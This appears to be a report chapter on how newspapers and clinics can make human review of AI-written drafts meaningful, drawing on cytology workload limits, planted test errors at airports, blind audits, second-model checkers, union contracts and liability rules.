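For more than thirty years, American laboratories have had to limit how many slides each person examines in a day. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills", laboratories whose screeners had an incentive to rush through cervical smears. The federal rules that followed allow one person to examine at most 100 slides a day (Paxton, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, 2010). The limit is proportionally lower for anyone who screens for less than eight hours, so it allows an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. California allows only 80 cervical slides. The revised standards that the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, proposed in August include the same limit.

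The number 100 is a ceiling. The regulation, reproduced on omb.report, requires a supervisor to set each screener's own limit after re-examining a tenth of the slides the screener judged normal, and to reconsider that limit at least every six months. The rules forbid laboratories from using the ceiling as a performance target, according to a 2012 presentation by the cytology society ASCT.

Laboratories have not always followed the spirit of this. An inspector told Paxton that laboratories set the limit at the maximum for 95% to 99% of their screeners, and that he had never known a laboratory to notice when it exceeded the limit. They watched the daily total but didn't adjust it for the hours each person had worked. The Food and Drug Administration doubled the daily limit to 200 slides for the first machine that pointed screeners to suspicious areas of a slide. Seven years later, the Mayo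 Clinic's director of cytology said that nobody yet knew how this affected accuracy. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who led a national committee on cytology, still considered workload limits a key reason quality had risen since 1988, though she conceded that the original numbers had no scientific basis.

A newspaper could use its own records to set a limit on how many summaries each editor approves. On the illustrative desk, where the best check lasted 8.9 minutes and each editor had 300 minutes a day, one editor could approve 33 summaries a day. Two editors could approve 66 instead of 200. The other 134 would not run, though most would be a small loss. A clinic has a harder choice because it can't leave a consultation unrecorded. Limiting the notes a doctor signs means limiting her appointments, so patients wait longer.

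Hiring more reviewers avoids this cost for a while. Naito shows why the relief is temporary if the load keeps growing by a fixed percentage. With a constant number of reviewers, the time until the load exceeds their capacity is

t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

where s is capacity divided by the present load and g is the load's yearly growth. An office with twice the reviewer time it needs, and a load that grows by 30% a year, is full after 2.6 years. If it doubles its staff now, it has 5.3 years. If it instead halves the growth to 15%, it has 5.0 years without hiring anyone, and if it stops the growth, it never fills up. Adding the same number of reviewers every year lengthens these periods but doesn't prevent the overload, since the load compounds and the hiring does not.

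Institutions that accept submissions from anyone have begun to limit them. The preprint server arXiv stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, partly to free its moderators for more substantial work, according to 404 Media. In 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, Naito reports. A newspaper generates its own drafts, so it can generate fewer.

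A limit on the number of drafts gives people a reason to make each one longer. In Naito's simulations, such a limit kept the load within capacity for all thirty years if the work per submission stayed the same. If that work grew by 10% to 40% a year, the load exceeded capacity in the fifth year in the median case, no later than with hiring alone. Naito also assumed, however, that running the limit would slow hiring. McClatchy's tool can write 200 to 1,500 words, so a quota of 33 versions would do little to limit the reviewing there without a rule about length. The laboratories handle a similar problem by weighting slides. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the areas the machine selected, and a full examination adds one more to the count.

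Naito prefers to limit reviewers' hours. Difficult items use up more of that time, and unfinished work waits for the next period. Too much work then makes the queue visibly longer, instead of quietly making the checks shorter. This works at a newspaper only if unchecked summaries stay unpublished, however long the queue gets.

### Quicker ways to find a fault

A more accurate model mainly saves an editor time, if she adjusts her checking to its error rate. Making faults quicker to find can both save time and let fewer errors through. In Lijo's formula, the share of drafts with an escaped error is proportional to κ, the average time to find a fault. If better software cuts κ from 5 minutes to 2.5 on the illustrative desk, the best check shortens from 8.9 minutes to 6.2 and escaped errors fall by half. Lijo has not tested this prediction. The best evidence from people is the study of default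 judgments, in which reviewers who had a list of requirements and linked documents worked faster and made fewer errors.

Quotations are the easiest to check, because an ordinary search program, with no language model, can compare every quoted phrase with the source and hold back a draft that contains one it can't find. Such a program would have stopped the council leader's invented remark. It would probably also have caught the fake quotations at Ars Technica and the New York Times, if the reporters had given it the original texts.

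Numbers need more care. According to the false summary of the school-meals audit, the caterer had kept $40,000. That figure does appear in the reporter's story, so a program that only looks for matching numbers would pass it. The editor has to see the number in context, so the software should show the summary's sentence beside the one from the story. For a medical note, it could list each medicine, dose and allergy separately, next to the part of the conversation it came from. Definite claims like these are easier to settle than general impressions of a note. In the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, the AI panel upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions.

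Marking changes helps when a model has revised an existing text, such as a standard letter, because the reader can see what the model deleted. It is nearly useless for a summary, which leaves out most of the original. Links don't reveal omissions either. To find omissions, the software has to list the important facts in the source and show which ones the draft lacks. Fox and colleagues' version listed about 39 facts per consultation. A doctor who spent three seconds on each would need about two minutes, and she may not have any more time than that.

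People can also start ticking the boxes in a structured check without looking. The software should therefore ask for something that requires looking, such as clicking on the sentence that supports the dose.

### Reviewers who know the material

An employer can reduce κ without buying anything by choosing a different reviewer. Suppose a reporter who has just filed a story needs one minute on average to find a fault in its summary, while an editor new to the story needs five. With the other costs unchanged, the best length for the reporter's check is 3.4 minutes. A three-minute check is almost long enough for her, but it is about a third as long as the editor's check should be.

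The table compares this with the other changes. The comparison uses the exponential detection curve and 200 drafts, ten of them faulty, except where the limit reduces the number.

| Change at the two-editor desk | Drafts published | Minutes per draft | Escaped errors a day | Escaped errors per 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 3 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Six editors instead of two | 200 | 9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
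| At most 33 drafts per editor | 66 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Software that halves the time to find a fault | 200 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Reporters check summaries of their own stories | 200 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The reporters would together spend ten hours a day on this, the same as the two editors did. The figures make the reporters look slightly better at this than they are, because a reporter who knows a fact may not notice that the summary leaves it out. For a story that could seriously hurt somebody, a second person who doesn't know the material should still read the summary. The arrangement also fails once the reporter has left.

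A clinic can do the equivalent by having the doctor sign the AI scribe's note while she still remembers the conversation. This requires reserving a few minutes at the end of each appointment, which uses time the scribe was supposed to free for patients.

### Planted errors

Airports have long tested baggage screeners during ordinary work. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately notifies her that it was a test. It also records the share of planted threats that each screener catches. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many airports in the European Union must retrain screeners who fall below a minimum, and that those screeners must pass an examination before they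 return. At the airport studied in the paper, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats.

That figure is reliable only if the images are realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and 34% looked wrongly placed or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws affected 65% of the images of trays of loose items, compared with 8% of those of bags. Similarly, if an editor can recognise a planted quotation because it is clumsier than the model's own errors, her score will be too high. The best source of planted errors is probably a file of the model's earlier errors that an editor, auditor or reader caught.

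Planted errors may help reviewers catch real errors, as well as measure how well they check. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with a T, followed by feedback, among the 250 real ones. But when students had to look for two letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra displays contained it.

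Finding a letter is very different from reading a summary, so the result may not carry over. If it does, a newspaper that plants only invented quotations will train its editors to look for those, and they may get no better at noticing when a summary leaves out the vote. The planted errors should match the mix of errors in the drafts, including omissions.

An editor will approve some of the errors planted for the test, so the publishing system has to recognise these drafts and restore the correct text before they reach readers. A hospital should not plant errors in live records at all. It can use copies or simulated consultations instead, although doctors will then recognise that they are being tested.

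A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors editors catch. If they catch 23 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could be from about 33% to 60%. Planting 200 errors would narrow that range to about 14 percentage points. A newspaper could spread them over several months, which would also show whether the rate falls after a staff cut.

### Blind audits

An audit looks for real errors in work that somebody has already signed. A second person takes a random sample and checks each item against its source, taking as much time as she needs. She shouldn't know who signed the work or how long they took.

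Auditing signed summaries shows how many errors the editors miss, which ordinary records don't show. Suppose the two editors correct 4.5 drafts a day, and an auditor finds 11 errors in 400 signed summaries. That is 2.75%, or 5.5 missed errors in a day's 200 summaries. The editors are therefore catching 4.5 of the day's 10 errors, or 45%.

Showing that an error rate is low takes a large sample. If the true rate is q, the chance that k randomly chosen drafts contain no error is (1 − q)^k. Setting this chance at 5% gives the number of clean drafts needed to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below q:

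k = ln(20) / −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

To show that the error rate is below a threshold q, the auditor needs about 3/q drafts without an error, which is 299 for a threshold of 1% and almost 3,000 for 0.1%. If she finds one error, she needs about 4.7/q drafts, or about 470 for the 1% threshold. This assumes that she catches every error. If she catches only 80% of them, she needs 3.75/q drafts instead of 3/q.

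Checking 299 drafts at twenty minutes each takes about 100 hours. The result applies only to drafts of the same kind, so an audit of weather summaries can't be used to judge court reports, and a new version of the model requires a new audit. Many small newspapers wouldn't have time to do this for every type of text, but they could still audit thirty drafts a month. Finding no errors in thirty drafts would show only that the error rate is below about 10%, but finding three would be reason enough to stop and investigate.

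Employers have a reason not to audit, because a report of a 3% error rate is useful both to managers and to the lawyer of anyone who sues the newspaper for defamation. Laboratories don't have this choice, because re-examination is compulsory, and the supervisor uses the result to set the screener's workload limit. A newspaper that uses audits only to rank or discipline its editors will make them more anxious without giving them more time.

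### A second model before the person

A second model can check every draft against its source before a person reads it, as at VG, and it doesn't get tired. The strongest AI reviewer in Litvak's test of psychology papers caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and cost about 30 cents per paper. AI reviewers are good at judging what a text contains. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, the judgments of a model with access to the patient's record matched clinicians' on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries.

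False alarms make more work for the signer. That reviewer made 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper, and Litvak didn't check how many of the others were right. An editor with three minutes can't check 51 comments.

Omissions remain the weak point. Fox and colleagues tried several instructions, scoring methods and repeated votes, but these mostly changed how readily the reviewer raised an alarm. The methods that worked better first listed the facts in the source. If ten of the desk's 200 summaries leave out something important, the rates they measured on medical notes imply the following:

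| Type of AI reviewer | Omissions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the ordinary designs | 0.8 of 10 | 12 |
| Separate steps that list the facts, then check each | 2.5 of 10 | 5 |
| One long instruction to list and check the facts | 3.7 of 10 | 12 |

Even the best method misses most omissions. The version with separate steps has the advantage of identifying the missing fact, which an editor can deal with in seconds. An employer would have to tune any of these methods on its own texts, because the alarm settings from the test did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes.

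A second model is less useful for checking a draft if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Litvak's results are more encouraging, because the best system caught 71 errors alone and all eleven together caught 93. But all eleven missed the same seven errors, and they would have missed almost none in common if their misses had been independent. A newspaper should at least choose a second model from a different company.

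Naito objects that a checking program is itself unreliable, so somebody has to check it too. The objection holds for untested programs, since a person who approves a draft because one passed it certifies something that nobody has reviewed. But a newspaper can test a program far more easily than it can test an editor. It can run thousands of planted errors through the program overnight and repeat the test whenever the program changes. With such testing, the objection is much weaker for invented quotations but still strong for omissions.

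Somebody still has to answer for the faults that the second model misses. It shouldn't be the editor if she didn't choose the model, can't see its detection rate and doesn't know its alarm threshold. Whoever chooses the model and sets the threshold should sign for those decisions under their own name, with the test results attached. The editor then answers for the drafts she reviews, and her employer shouldn't cut her review time because a model has already checked them. The European labelling exception supports this, because an automated check does not count as human review.

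### Time records and the right to say no

A publishing system can record with each signature how long the draft was open and whether the signer opened the source. An editor who faces a formal warning can use this record as evidence that she had only ninety seconds to review the draft, as did everyone else on the desk.

It is less useful for improving checking, because an open window doesn't prove that anyone was reading. Locking the approval button for three minutes probably wouldn't help much either. Becker and colleagues review earlier search experiments in which people still missed rare targets when they had to wait before answering. A manager could also use the records to hurry the slowest editors, just as laboratories can turn a limit into a quota. The most useful figure is the average for the whole desk, sent to whoever sets the volume of work. It should be calculated automatically,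 because the laboratory breaches came to light only when an inspector worked out the figures.

A right to refuse lets the signer send back a draft, or leave it for tomorrow, without having to justify the lost output. Using it does little harm where the work can wait, but more in a clinic where the next doctor needs the note that evening. There is hardly any direct evidence about how often signers would use such a right, but it probably depends on what happens when they do nothing. An editor can block an unchecked draft by doing nothing if it expires at the end of the shift, but if drafts are published automatically, she has to object to every bad one in time, while the queue grows.

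Employers can also make the right to refuse useless by treating refusals as poor performance. Counting refusals is a simple way to test for this. If a desk approves 200 drafts a day for six months and never sends one back, either the model is exceptionally good or the editors don't feel free to refuse.

### What a contract can fix

The president of the NewsGuild, the main American union for journalists, told Axios in *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) that between 85 and 90 of the union's contracts now have explicit AI provisions. Such provisions can change what employers do. Politico, for example, lost an arbitration and then dismantled the AI tools that the union had challenged.

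The usual promise is that a person will review the text. Nieman Lab reported that in 2024 Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and PCMag, agreed that AI content needs "the editorial review of human beings with editing responsibilities". McClatchy later removed a very similar sentence from a draft contract and declined to include a policy on correcting errors in AI-created work, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026). McClatchy can't easily argue that the sentence is unworkable, since another publisher had already accepted similar wording.

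A contract that promises editorial review would be easier to enforce if it set a numerical limit on each editor's workload. If it limited each editor to 33 summaries a day, an arbitrator could count them without having to decide what "editorial review" means. The contract would need to adjust the limit for length and set a date for reconsidering it, because a better tool may justify a higher limit. The laboratories' experience suggests that managers would soon treat 33 as the expected output, so the contract should also forbid using the limit as a quota.

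Protection against layoffs indirectly supports review by keeping reviewers on staff. The contract that journalists at TIME ratified in May 2026 has such protections, according to NewsGuild of NY (2026), though it covers just over 50 people. According to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*, many contracts also create a joint committee of managers and union members to discuss AI. That committee would be a natural place to send the audit results. These measures reach only staff with a union, which seldom includes the freelancers or managers who also sign.

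### Who pays for an escaped error

Liability can change how much checking an employer finds worthwhile. In the earlier example, an escaped error took ten hours to deal with, and the best length for a check was 8.9 minutes. If the newspaper bears only a third of that loss and the misquoted person bears the rest, the same formula gives the newspaper a best length of 3.2 minutes, so its managers may be rational to allow only three. If a court makes the newspaper bear the full loss, they have a reason to allow nearly nine.

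The organisation is also the better target for liability because it can change how work is reviewed, while an editor who has to pay damages can only be more careful within the same three minutes. Courts can already hold the employer liable, either vicariously or for how it organised the work. A legislature could go further and have courts presume that the employer was careless unless it can show how much time its reviewers had. Employers with good records could easily rebut that presumption.

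However, liability works slowly and helps only people who discover the error and can afford to sue. An organisation may respond by buying insurance and changing nothing else. Insurers could prevent this by asking for audit results before they set the premium, much as they ask about fire alarms.

A vendor can share the cost of its software's errors by promising to indemnify customers against them. This gives the company that can improve the model a reason to do so. Several vendors instead require customers to indemnify them. A large hospital group may have the bargaining power to change that term, but a small practice rarely does.

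The value of a vendor's promise to pay for errors depends on its wording. If the vendor pays only when the clinic "properly reviewed" the draft, it can blame the signer for almost every missed error, since a proper review would by definition have caught it. A better condition is one the clinic can prove it met, such as giving signers an agreed number of minutes to review each note. A complete indemnity would give the clinic less reason to look for errors, because it would never have to pay for them.

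### Whether signers would stop caring

Many professionals will object that these measures weaken the sense of duty that makes a signature valuable. A doctor who knows that the hospital or the vendor will pay may read less closely, and an editor can blame every mistake on her workload. The objection is partly right, because contracts that forbid discipline for any AI error do protect people who had time to check and didn't.

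But the employer limits how much care an individual can take. The best evidence comes from patent examiners, who granted more patents as their hours per application fell. Moriarty, drawing on her experience with laboratories, thought that testing individual screeners had done little for quality, whereas limiting their workload had done a great deal. One reason she gave is that the tests use unusually clear slides, so they don't identify screeners who fail in their daily work.

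If only the signer is held responsible for errors, the manager who controls workload and staffing can double the number of drafts without facing any consequences. Holding the manager responsible for that decision doesn't reduce the signer's responsibility. A partner in a medical practice who chose the AI scribe and sets her own appointments has both responsibilities and can't pass either on.

For everyone else, the audit and time records can help separate the two by showing whether an editor skipped a ten-second search for a quotation or missed an omission that unhurried auditors take fifteen minutes to find. Even a careful editor could not reliably have caught that omission in three minutes, so the person who set that limit should answer for it.
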